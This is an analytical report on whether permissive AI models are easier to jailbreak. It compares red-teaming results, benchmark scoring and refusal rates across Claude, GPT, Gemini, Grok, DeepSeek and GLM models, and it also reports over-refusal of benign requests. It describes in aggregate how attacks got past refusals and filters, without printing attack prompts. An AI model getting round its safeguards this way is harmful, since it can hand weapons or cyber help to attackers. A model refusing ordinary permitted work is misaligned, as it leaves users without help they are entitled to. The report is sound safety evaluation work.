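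The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a jailbreak. If 3 in 1,000 random attacks worked, the chance of seeing no success in 1,000 tries would be about 5% (0.997 to the power of 1,000). Seeing none therefore gives about 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, and finding a jailbreak at that rate would cost roughly $14,000. Timm and colleagues give the same bound wherever they found no universal jailbreak. The bound can't be used to tell whether Claude is harder to break than GPT, or how far the true cost for either model exceeds $14,000.

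In August, the security company F5 (2026) also ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last.

### Refusals that were there and broke

Timm and colleagues also sent each of the 360 requests directly ten times, and counted a request as answered if any of the ten replies complied. Claude answered none of the requests, GPT and Gemini one each, and Grok 15. All 15 were technical questions with no stated intent, which fits a policy of refusing when criminal intent is clear.

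Grok refused about 96% of these requests when asked directly, so its poor result can't come from requests it would have answered without a jailbreak. Its direct compliance was highest on radiological and nuclear requests, where it answered seven of 72. A universal jailbreak in that category must get answers to at least 54 of the 72, so it must succeed on at least 47 (72%) of the 65 that Grok had refused.

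All four models could also recognise the requests as harmful. Timm and colleagues asked the models to label the requests instead of answering them, and counted blocked attempts as harmful. The only error was Grok labelling one explosives request harmless.

The results by domain show more clearly what engineering can do. The table gives the more careful cost estimates for the two weaker models. It also gives the share of direct requests that each developer's system blocked before the model generated anything, which was 100% for Claude's system.

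| Domain | Grok 4.5, cost | Grok 4.5, blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked | GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | 39% | $307 | 1% | 1% |
| Biological | over $14,200 | 82% | over $14,200 | 99% | 90% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 6% | $393 | 0% | 11% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% | 8% |
| Cyber | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% | 88% |

Grok and Gemini both resisted jailbreaks in biology, the one domain where their developers blocked most direct requests. The expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they produced about as many against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3, or more. xAI apparently strengthened its safeguards only in biology.

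Blocking requests before they reach the model is not sufficient to prevent jailbreaks, and it is not always necessary. Grok's system blocked 39% of the chemical requests, but Grok was still easiest to break in chemistry. GPT's system blocked hardly any chemical or explosives requests, yet GPT resisted jailbreaks in both domains, presumably because of its training or later safeguards.

Gleave gave two explanations for why safeguards are stronger in biology. The first is that developers started there, partly because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and safeguards take about a year to mature. The second is that biology has a clearer boundary between harmful and harmless requests, whereas much of the sensitive knowledge in chemistry has ordinary industrial uses. If the second explanation is right, chemistry is harder to safeguard as well as neglected.

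Another result seems to conflict with the threshold account. If that account is right, openly harmful requests should need more disguise than technical ones because they look more suspicious. Without an attack, all four models refused every openly harmful request. Gleave said that under attack, these requests were barely harder to unlock than the technical ones. The threshold account could still hold if attacks hide stated intent very well. But attacks may instead disable refusal whatever the request looks like, as one would expect if refusal training is shallow.

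### Does every weakness have a known defence?

FAR.AI argues in its launch post that developers could have prevented these failures with existing technology. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires that no known or easily discovered version of the tested attacks reliably gets usable help in the five domains. Other developers already run defences that meet this requirement and have described them publicly.

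Claude and GPT withstood the same attacks, which supports this explanation. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks either. But known defences can take a long time to build, and Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work. They also compared finished products and did not add a defence to Grok and retest it, so the leaderboard can't show which measure would have made the difference.

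Timm and colleagues sent only harmful requests, so their results also can't show how the security affects ordinary users. Gleave once asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and the system treated it as a biology question and switched to an older model. If Anthropic achieves some of its robustness by blocking anything that resembles biology, part of Claude's advantage comes from a lower threshold for blocking, which would partly support the permissiveness explanation. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that counts both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, but a composite score can't settle the question unless the two rates are also shown separately.

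Resisting these attacks is also a modest achievement. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target, and Gleave thinks a determined expert can still break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within weeks. Gliha and Freeman reported in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (2026) that investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) got past the safeguards of four major platforms and obtained plans for an explosive and for attacks on the electrical grid. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) names the four platforms and reports that each took under 12 hours. GAO ran these tests in the spring, probably on earlier models. Its investigators also needed only one plan from each platform, not an attack that works on most of a domain.

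The gap between developers seems to have persisted beyond the July models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released to testers by November 2026, the chance is 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it is 1.4% and 2.9%. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking chemical help would have an even chance of succeeding within about 12 attempts on Gemini and 50 on GPT. These rates aren't comparable with FAR.AI's costs, but the developers rank in the same order on both measures.

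### Is Gemini a counterexample?

Google does not market Gemini as permissive, yet it was easy to break, which suggests that a model can be vulnerable without a permissive policy. Gemini also refused all but one of FAR.AI's 360 direct requests, so its refusals covered the domains tested almost completely.

Gemini is not an especially strict model, though. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro tested on FORTRESS refused fewer than 2% of benign prompts, which suggests a high threshold for refusing. FAR.AI's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to write persuasion on harmful topics, without a jailbreak. Google may simply have built a permissive model without advertising it. Gemini therefore shows that a model can break easily even if its developer hasn't announced a permissive policy, but it doesn't show that the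 threshold is irrelevant. A model that refused many benign requests and still broke this easily would be a better counterexample.

### A common cause

A developer that spends little on safety may train its model to refuse few requests and leave the remaining refusals weak. Permissive models would then be easier to jailbreak on average, even if permissiveness itself had no effect. Developers' priorities do differ. Gleave said that when FAR.AI reports a severe universal jailbreak, one developer may reply that fixing it isn't on the roadmap, while another treats a similar result as an emergency.

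Spending could plausibly explain part of the −0.78 rank correlation between risk and over-refusal on FORTRESS, but to explain all of it, spending would have to be the dominant influence on both. If spending affected both linearly and nothing else linked them, their correlation would be the product of each one's correlation with spending. If we treat the rank correlation as an ordinary one, those two correlations would have to be about 0.88 and −0.88 to produce −0.78. Correlations of 0.6 and −0.6 would produce only −0.36.

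The objection also applies to the leaderboard. Anthropic and OpenAI may have both spent more on filters and chosen lower thresholds, and a comparison between companies can't separate the two. Comparisons within one company are more informative because they hold its general attitude to safety roughly constant. Grok and Gemini's strong resistance to biology jailbreaks, and the improvement in that resistance from Grok 4.3 to 4.5, suggest that engineering is the cause, although xAI and Google could have lowered the threshold for biology at the same time.

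A permissive policy might also reduce safety spending, because a company that regards refusals as a defect has less reason to pay for better ones. The policy would then indirectly make the model easier to break, and the company could avoid this by paying for strong safeguards on the few things it does prohibit.

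## The case that part of the gap comes from whose rules the test applies

A jailbreak benchmark includes a list of requests that models should refuse, and it counts an answer to any of them as a successful attack. Developers disagree about what belongs on such a list. If the list includes a request that a developer allows its model to answer, the model loses marks for behaving as intended. Permissive models might look easier to jailbreak than they are because testers mark them by stricter companies' rules.

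### Three kinds of "success"

When a model under attack answers a request on the test's list, the answer may be one the developer permits. Or the developer may forbid it but not have trained the model to refuse it, so the model would have answered without the attack. The answer is a jailbreak in the strict sense only if the developer forbids it, the model refuses when asked directly, and the attack gets around that refusal.

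| Kind of answer | Developer's rules | Asked directly | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Allow it | Answers | Answers |
| Forbidden but not enforced | Forbid it | Answers | Answers |
| Forbidden, enforced and bypassed | Forbid it | Refuses | Answers |

The break rate excludes the first two rows. Telling them apart requires the developer's rules, which may be vague, missing, or available only after the test.

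Mistral's first chat model, Mistral 7B Instruct, is an example. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found in *XSTest* that it fully complied with 64% of 200 unsafe prompts, including some about illegal drugs and violent assault. They told Mistral, which soon added a release note calling the model intentionally unmoderated. After that, answers that a reader could have put down to poor safety training counted as permitted.

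It can also be hard to tell an unenforced rule from a bypassed one, because models answer with some randomness. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with the randomness turned up and no attack. The model answered 83% of them at least once. An earlier study that sent the same requests once each had reported 31%. If a model usually refuses a request but sometimes answers it, its developer has only partly enforced the rule, and a user can get an answer by repeating the request, without a jailbreak.

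### Where the benchmarks get their rules

HarmBench contains 510 requests, called behaviours. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarise the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. They used the summary as a guide for writing requests that they judged would break laws or widely held norms. They did not use the policies of xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek.

The 510 requests cover cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities and general harm. They include 200 plain requests, 100 for copyrighted text, 100 with a background document and 110 with an image. One sample request is for a personalised email spreading a false claim of election fraud. A developer with a narrow refusal policy could well allow that email and still forbid everything about chemical weapons.

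Mazeika and colleagues anticipated some of this. They tried to leave out requests that most people would make for innocent reasons, such as writing encryption functions. They also acknowledged that developers want to prevent different behaviours, and sorted the requests into categories so that each developer could look at the ones it cares about, which a single overall score doesn't allow.

Another problem with using acceptable use policies as a source is that they define what customers may do with a product, not what a model should refuse. A company can ban political campaigning in its terms and enforce the ban by closing accounts rather than by having the model refuse requests.

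Some test sets don't match the policies they cite. Chouldechova and colleagues reused 160 requests written for an earlier study, ten for each of 16 categories in companies' usage policies. That study reported that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time on political activities, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against the policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two allowed requests. Suppose a model answers eight of the ten, including the two allowed ones. Dropping those two lowers its rate from 80% to 75%. Dropping the borderline cases too leaves one request, so the rate can only be 0% or 100%.

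*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a much wider set of rules. It combines eight government regulations with 16 policies from nine companies into 314 risk categories, covered by 5,694 prompts. The companies include DeepSeek and Mistral but not xAI. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends that benchmarks make clear whose values define harm, and credits AIR-Bench's categories with doing so. But because the categories combine rules from many sources, a model can lose marks for something its own developer never prohibited.

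A refusal scores 1, an ambiguous reply 0.5 and real help 0, even if the help comes with a disclaimer. Some of the prompts use an uncommon dialect or claim the backing of an authority, which are mild forms of attack. AIR-Bench therefore mostly measures coverage. The Future of Life Institute tabulated scores from an October 2025 release:

| Model | Average | System and operational | Content safety | Societal | Legal and rights |
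|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Grok 4 and R1 score about the same on system and operational risks and on content safety. Grok's average is lower mainly because of its score on societal risks, which include political persuasion. One would expect a model from a developer that values open political speech to score lower there, though societal risks also include fraud.

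Zeng and colleagues also scored models against their own developers' policies. Anthropic's Claude 3 models refused more than 90% of the prompts in most of the categories that Anthropic's policy lists, but less than 20% in one of them, advice in regulated industries such as medicine and law. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average refusal rate in the categories that OpenAI's policy lists fell from above 60% in older versions to below 40% in the newest.

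OpenAI had meanwhile removed military uses from its policy, and the newer versions refused fewer than 10% of the prompts on that subject. But this was only one of about 31 categories, so it could have lowered the average refusal rate by only about three percentage points. Most of the fall must have come from requests that OpenAI's policy still forbade, so it would still appear if the models were scored by OpenAI's own rules.

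### How much rescoring can change

Suppose a benchmark has 50 prompts and a model answers 30 of them, for an attack success rate of 60%. If the developer permits ten of those answers, a fair tester drops those ten prompts. The model has then answered 20 of 40, so its rate falls to 50%. If it had answered all 50, its rate would stay at 100% however many prompts the tester dropped.

More generally, let r be the original rate and f the share of prompts dropped, and assume that the model answered every dropped prompt. The new rate is (r − f) / (1 − f), and the fall is f(1 − r) / (1 − f). The fall shrinks to nothing as r approaches 100%. Dropping a fifth of the prompts has these effects:

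| Original rate | Rate after rescoring | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12.5% | 17.5 |
| 60% | 50% | 10 |
| 90% | 87.5% | 2.5 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

The test's choice of rules can explain part of a moderate attack success rate, but it can't explain a rate near 100%, such as DeepSeek-R1's in Cisco's test of 50 HarmBench prompts, unless the developer permits nearly everything the prompts ask for.

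The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of AIR-Bench xAI would have to permit to close the gap. If we treat the scores as shares of prompts refused, Grok 4 answered 60% and GPT-5 answered 7%. For Grok's rate to fall to 7%, xAI would have to permit about 57% of all the prompts, nearly every one Grok answered. To match Gemini 2.5 Pro's 26%, it would have to permit about 46%. AIR-Bench is broad enough that xAI may permit a large share of the prompts, but probably not that many.

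The same check works for Grok 4's score of 0.40 on HarmBench. According to Stanford AIMS, HELM's version has 400 items, the same number as the original without its image-based items, so about a quarter should be requests for copyrighted text. If Grok answered all 100 and xAI permits all of them, excluding them would lower Grok's failure rate from 60% to 47%. That is a real difference, but Grok would still be far behind GPT-5.

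Rescoring makes no difference for requests that every developer forbids, such as the weapons and cyber requests on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Grok 4.5 refused about 96% of these when asked directly, but known attacks then got it to answer most of them in four of the five domains.

Scoring every model by its own developer's rules also has problems. A model whose developer prohibited nothing would get a perfect score, and fraud does the same harm to its victim whether or not the developer permitted the model to help.

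Scores based on different rules are also hard to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities, which requires a coherent definition of success. If xAI's model is tested on 20 prompts and OpenAI's on 45, a difference in their rates may come entirely from the prompts. A better approach is to compare the models only on requests that both developers forbid.

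Developers' rulebooks can also be poor scoring guides. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against rulebooks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with each company's own model as the judge. Anthropic's model followed its rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. But OpenAI's rules on imminent harm required models to give only generic advice, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR. Many of the rules also concern tone or style, and breaking one of those isn't dangerous.

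Even with agreed rules, the automated judge can create a gap between models. If α is the share of requests that the model really answered, the expected measured rate is:

(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each answer half the requests, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rate is 60% for the first system and 46% for the second, because the judge makes different errors on each. It catches 90% of the first system's real successes and wrongly counts 30% of its failures as successes, while for the second system it catches 76% and wrongly counts 16%. That 14-point gap is larger than the effect of dropping ten permitted prompts in the example above.

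### Do measures of permissiveness agree?

Finding out whether permissive models are easier to jailbreak requires a measure of permissiveness that doesn't depend on attacks. Several exist, but they don't agree well.

Röttger and colleagues found that Mistral 7B Instruct fully refused 0.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, while Llama 2 with its original system prompt refused 38%. But current models have similar scores, and Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page, which covers 81 models, lists the benchmark as saturated.

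SpeechMap, a volunteer project, asks models to write contentious speech and reports how often they fully comply. Mistral Large 3 scored 98.1% and Grok 4 scored 98%. Grok 4 Fast first scored about 78%. After xAI changed its system prompt and asked for a retest, the model scored 94% with reasoning and 98% without. Reasoning made a much larger difference for Grok 4.20, which scored 98.2% with it and 62.6% without it in a later SpeechMap update.

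SpeechMap's judges agree much more closely on overall scores than on individual replies. Most of the models it tested as judges agreed with the original judge on slightly less than 80% of a sample of replies. But when SpeechMap replaced the original judge and rescored 569,000 replies, the overall compliance rate only moved from 63.8% to 63.6%.

Nous Research, which makes the permissive open-weight Hermes models, built the RefusalBench test from 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories, including suicide and human trafficking, where refusals raise the score. Hermes 4 scored 57.1 with reasoning and 43.2 without, compared with 51.3 for Grok 4, 24.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 11.3 for GPT-5.

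Grok was permissive about speech in all of these tests. The Future of Free Speech, which tried more than 500 prompts on political and social issues, also ranked Grok 4 first for openness. But it ranked GPT-5 second, while SpeechMap ranked OpenAI 16th out of 19 developers. This may be partly because SpeechMap averages all of a developer's recent models, but GPT-5 also came near the bottom of Nous Research's list.

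DeepSeek-R1 is even harder to classify as strict or permissive. Its May 2025 version scored 16.7 on Nous Research's test, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4, which would make it fairly strict. Yet on FORTRESS, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more than 30 times as many benign prompts as R1.

A different test with the same name, Applied Scientific's *RefusalBench*, covers only biology. It has 47 sets of three prompts that describe similar tasks at different levels of risk, plus a separate group of prompts that any model should refuse. The table shows the share of each type of prompt that a model refused. The last column is the benign refusal rate plus the benchmark's discrimination score, which is the refusal rate on dangerous prompts minus the rate on benign ones.

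| Model | Benign | Dual-use | Clearly dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 17% | 96% |
| GLM-5 | 0% | 9% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Grok and Mistral Large 3 have similar SpeechMap scores but respond very differently to biology requests. Grok 4.20 refuses every clearly dangerous request and almost no harmless ones, while Mistral Large 3 refuses almost nothing. A model can evidently be permissive about speech but not about weapons. A study that ranked models by SpeechMap scores and then attacked them with biology requests would be comparing two mostly unrelated things.

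### GLM-5.2 and the difference between coverage and resistance

One recent evaluation measured coverage and jailbreak resistance separately. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports how the model handled sensitive biology questions and malicious cyber requests, first without a jailbreak and then with a public one. For the 30 cyber requests, CAISI used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. It recorded how often a model fully complied and how much relevant detail its answers contained.

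GLM-5.2 answered more of the biology questions than the US models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models did. It refused most of the malicious cyber requests with or without a jailbreak. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed in both subjects. CAISI judged it moderately robust to jailbreaks.

Under attack, GLM-5.2 also answered more biology questions than the US models, so a ranking by attack success rate would make it look easier to jailbreak. But it answered many of those questions without a jailbreak, and the attacks seem to have added little. If models that refuse fewer questions always had weaker refusals, the attacks should have overcome most of the refusals GLM-5.2 did give. GLM-5.2 is therefore at least a partial example of a model that refuses relatively little but whose refusals mostly hold, which is the case that best separates the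 explanations.

GLM-5.2 is only one example, and public jailbreaks are a fairly easy test. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, while the US models had their filters switched on, so some of the gap in coverage may come from the filters rather than from training. The lack of filters also put GLM-5.2 at a disadvantage on jailbreak resistance, which makes its result there more impressive.

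The cyber requests also all stated a malicious purpose, which makes them easy to recognise. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-development tasks to carry out as an agent, without openly malicious wording, the model refused none of them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar result from SaferAI, a non-profit. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

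GLM-5.2 thus seems to refuse requests that state malicious intent more readily than requests for dangerous work. CAISI chose the requests itself and didn't score the answers against Z.ai's rules, so those rules may allow the answers, or may forbid them but go unenforced.

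## DeepSeek, and whether high attack success needs a permissive policy

DeepSeek's models may be the opposite case from GLM-5.2. If DeepSeek forbids a great deal and nearly every attack on its models still succeeds, then a high attack success rate doesn't require a permissive policy. This conclusion depends on what DeepSeek wanted its models to refuse, which is harder to establish than how often attacks succeeded.

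### Cisco's test of R1

The best-known result dates from the end of January 2025, soon after R1's release. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania ran an automated jailbreaking algorithm on 50 prompts drawn at random from HarmBench. They set the temperature to 0 so that the models' answers would vary as little as possible. The algorithm found a jailbreak for R1 on all 50 prompts, and the assessment cost less than $50.

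Cisco charted DeepSeek's attack success rate against those of other models, and the news reports that copied the chart contain some errors. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* gives 96% for Llama 3.1 405B and 86% for "GPT 1.5 Pro", which doesn't exist. HackSignal's *DeepSeek AI Model Shows Critical Security Flaws in Cisco Testing* gives 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o is the only other model listed in SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*, so the 86% must be its rate.

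| Model | Attack success rate | Prompts broken, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96% | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 18 |
| o1-preview | 26% | 13 |

Fifty successes in 50 tries give 95% confidence that the attack works on more than about 94% of such prompts, because an attack with a 94.2% success rate would succeed all 50 times only 5% of the time. The result doesn't show that R1 was weaker than Llama, which resisted on only two prompts. If the two models were equally easy to break and two of the 100 attacks failed, both failures would be on Llama about one time in four.

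Cisco doesn't report how many of the 50 prompts R1 would have answered without an attack. The break rate is 100% regardless, because the attack worked on every prompt, including any that R1 would otherwise have refused. But the number of refusals it broke depends on that missing figure. In later tests, R1 gave unsafe responses to between 30% and 65% of plain HarmBench requests. At those rates, Cisco's attack would have broken only about 35 or 17 refusals, and the lower bound on the break rate would drop to about 92% or 84%, which is still very high.

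On FORTRESS, Llama 3.1 405B had almost the same risk and over-refusal scores as o1, but Cisco's attack success rate was 70 points higher on Llama than on o1-preview, an earlier version of o1. The FORTRESS prompts were fixed, and their writers hadn't tried them on Llama, whereas Cisco's algorithm searched for a jailbreak for each prompt. Llama could evidently resist attacks developed on other models but was still vulnerable to a search. The ranking of models depends heavily on the attack, and in this case their over-refusal rates would not have predicted the gap under Cisco's.

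### Did reasoning training weaken R1?

R1 is a reasoning model, trained to write out its working before it answers. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and distillation, may have compromised R1's safety. Cisco's own results fit this poorly, because the model that resisted best, o1-preview, is also a reasoning model, and Llama 3.1 405B resisted less well without being one. Cisco describes distillation as training smaller models to imitate a larger one. R1 was the larger model, so distillation in this sense can't have weakened it.

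A better comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model that DeepSeek built from the same base model as R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) compares the two on 200 HarmBench requests. When asked directly, R1 gave 60 harmful answers and V3 gave 36. Half of the difference came from chemical and biological requests, where R1 answered 13 of 28 and V3 answered one.

R1 was clearly more willing to answer direct requests, but when it did refuse, its refusals were hardly easier to break. The same study used R1 to write jailbreaks and tried them on both models and on two small ones from Google and Meta. The last column is calculated from the other two.

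| Model | Harmful answers, asked directly | Harmful answers, under attack | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0% | 72.5% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.0% | 66.0% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% | 76.0% | 72% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.5% | 73.0% | 73% |

Gemma refused almost everything when asked directly, but jailbreaks overcame a larger share of its refusals than of R1's. If permissiveness weakened the refusals that remain, we would expect R1 to have lost the larger share. However, R1's remaining refusals may have been for more blatant requests, and all the jailbreaks came from one model.

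DeepSeek's own figures show a much bigger gap between R1 and V3. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) appended a safety report to their paper *DeepSeek-R1*, which later appeared in *Nature*. They wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, on subjects from discrimination to cybercrime, and combined them at random with jailbreaks from a set of 2,232. GPT-4o judged whether each response was unsafe. The last column gives the break rate, calculated by applying the formula to those judgements.

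| Model | Unsafe, asked directly | Unsafe, under attack | Approximate break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% | 81% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that R1's inherent safety is moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is accurate for direct requests, where the two models are about three points apart, but under attack R1 gave unsafe responses nearly three times as often as GPT-4o. Two models that are about equally permissive can therefore differ greatly in how well they resist jailbreaks. Some of the difference may come from OpenAI's filters, which GPT-4o had and R1 didn't. But V3 had no filter either, and it resisted attacks far better than R1.

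This is hard to reconcile with *Thoughtology*, where R1 and V3 broke at almost the same rate. The most likely reason is again that the attacks differed. The jailbreaks R1 generated in that study overcame most refusals on every model, which left little room for the models to differ, whereas V3 seems to have resisted most of the jailbreaks in DeepSeek's collection.

Another possible reason is that R1's written reasoning can contain harmful material even if its final answer doesn't. On HarmBench, Guo and colleagues gave V3 a safety score of 67.0 and R1 35.0, both without filters. With the reasoning hidden, R1's score rose to 58.0, so about 23 of the 32 points between the two models came from reasoning text, which V3 doesn't produce. R1 was the first large reasoning model whose reasoning outsiders could read, so a test that scores everything a model writes puts R1 at a disadvantage against models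 whose developers hide the reasoning.

Guo and colleagues attribute R1's poor HarmBench score to copyright, because R1 writes out song lyrics on request. That can't be the whole explanation. Even if R1 failed all 100 of HarmBench's copyright requests, its overall failure rate of 65% means it also failed about half of the rest.

Studies of other reasoning models give little support to the idea that reasoning itself weakens safety. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3.1 in two modes, and jailbreak prompts succeeded 34.4% of the time without reasoning and 25.0% with it. The percentages fit a set of 96 prompts, so a gap of that size could be chance, but it isn't evidence that reasoning made the model less safe. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found ten times as many unsafe responses from R1 as from OpenAI's o3-mini, which also reasons. Cisco later found that Grok 4.1 Fast resisted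 attacks much better with reasoning switched on.

Training a model to reason without also training it to be safe can make it less safe. *OpenThoughts* (2025) tested three versions of a small open reasoning model. The share of HarmBench requests that the model answered harmfully rose from 36.8% to 42.8% and then 55.5%, and the last version had no explicit safety training. That version also refused 5.6% of harmless prompts, up from 2.4% in the version before it. A higher threshold for refusing would have lowered that share. In the signal detection model from earlier, discrimination fell from about 2.2 to 1.5 between those two versions, which means the last one was worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

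Something similar may have happened to R1. Its developer did give it some safety training. The last of R1's four main training stages rewarded safety along with helpfulness and reasoning, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), but *Thoughtology* describes the safety training as not extensive. None of these studies varied spending, so Cisco's point about low cost remains a guess.

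### What DeepSeek wanted R1 to refuse

The safety report gives the clearest statement of DeepSeek's rules, printing the instructions for the filter on the company's official service. Their 11 standards are much broader than xAI's refusal policy. Responses must not give advice on making weapons or drugs, on hacking, or on online fraud. They also must not explain how to exploit legal loopholes, use profanity, predict lottery numbers without objective analysis, or glorify "counter-mainstream culture". A disclaimer doesn't excuse unsafe content, and the instructions include a warning to the reviewer to watch for jailbreaks.

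After each round of conversation, the filter compares the user's message with a list of sensitive keywords. If there is a match, it sends the conversation and the 11 standards to V3 to check whether the conversation breaks them. The system can then retract the response.

DeepSeek also had to follow political rules. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, reports that Chinese platforms must comply with "core socialist values". DeepSeek's chatbot changed the subject when users asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, although a reworded request got an accurate answer. CAISI later found political censorship in DeepSeek models that it had downloaded and run itself. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, infers that the censorship is built into the models rather than applied by an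 external filter. If so, DeepSeek had trained its models to avoid some subjects, which a company opposed to refusals on principle probably wouldn't do.

DeepSeek's handling of training data is also consistent with this. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company says it screens out raw data containing hate speech, pornography and violence.

Some evidence suggests that DeepSeek's policy is permissive. Guo and colleagues prefer a safe, informative answer to a refusal, and their multilingual test gave five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. Scoring models this way will tend to produce few refusals, and R1 refused very few of the benign prompts on FORTRESS. DeepSeek also released R1's weights under the MIT License, which doesn't restrict what people use the model for, and it advises companies that deploy R1 to add a filter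 and adapt the standards to their needs. The 11 standards are also rules for the filter, and DeepSeek may have trained R1 on a shorter list.

On balance, R1 was permissive in effect but not by design. DeepSeek may well have wanted fewer refusals, but it didn't want the model to help people make weapons or commit fraud, and R1 often helped with both when asked. This limits how much R1's results could improve if they were scored by DeepSeek's own rules. The main exception is copyright, which the 11 standards don't mention by name, so DeepSeek may not have minded the song lyrics.

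The safety report also shows what happens when the policy stays the same and the developer adds a safeguard.

| | Unsafe, asked directly | Unsafe, under attack | Rejected, asked directly | Rejected, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |

The filter reduced R1's unsafe responses by 95% under attack and by about two-thirds on direct requests. With the filter, R1 was safer under attack than on direct requests. The jailbreaks may have been easier to filter because they contained words on the keyword list or looked like the manipulation that the reviewer was told to expect.

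The same weights thus produced both an alarming result and a good one, which favours the engineering explanation. However, DeepSeek ran this test itself, and nobody adapted the attacks to the filter. All the questions touched on sensitive subjects, so the rise in rejections doesn't show how often the filter would block ordinary users. If it blocks them often, part of the improvement came from a lower threshold for rejection.

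### CAISI's test of R1-0528

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528 (a May 2025 update of R1), answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Ticong gives 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for American models, which may cover different models or kinds of request.

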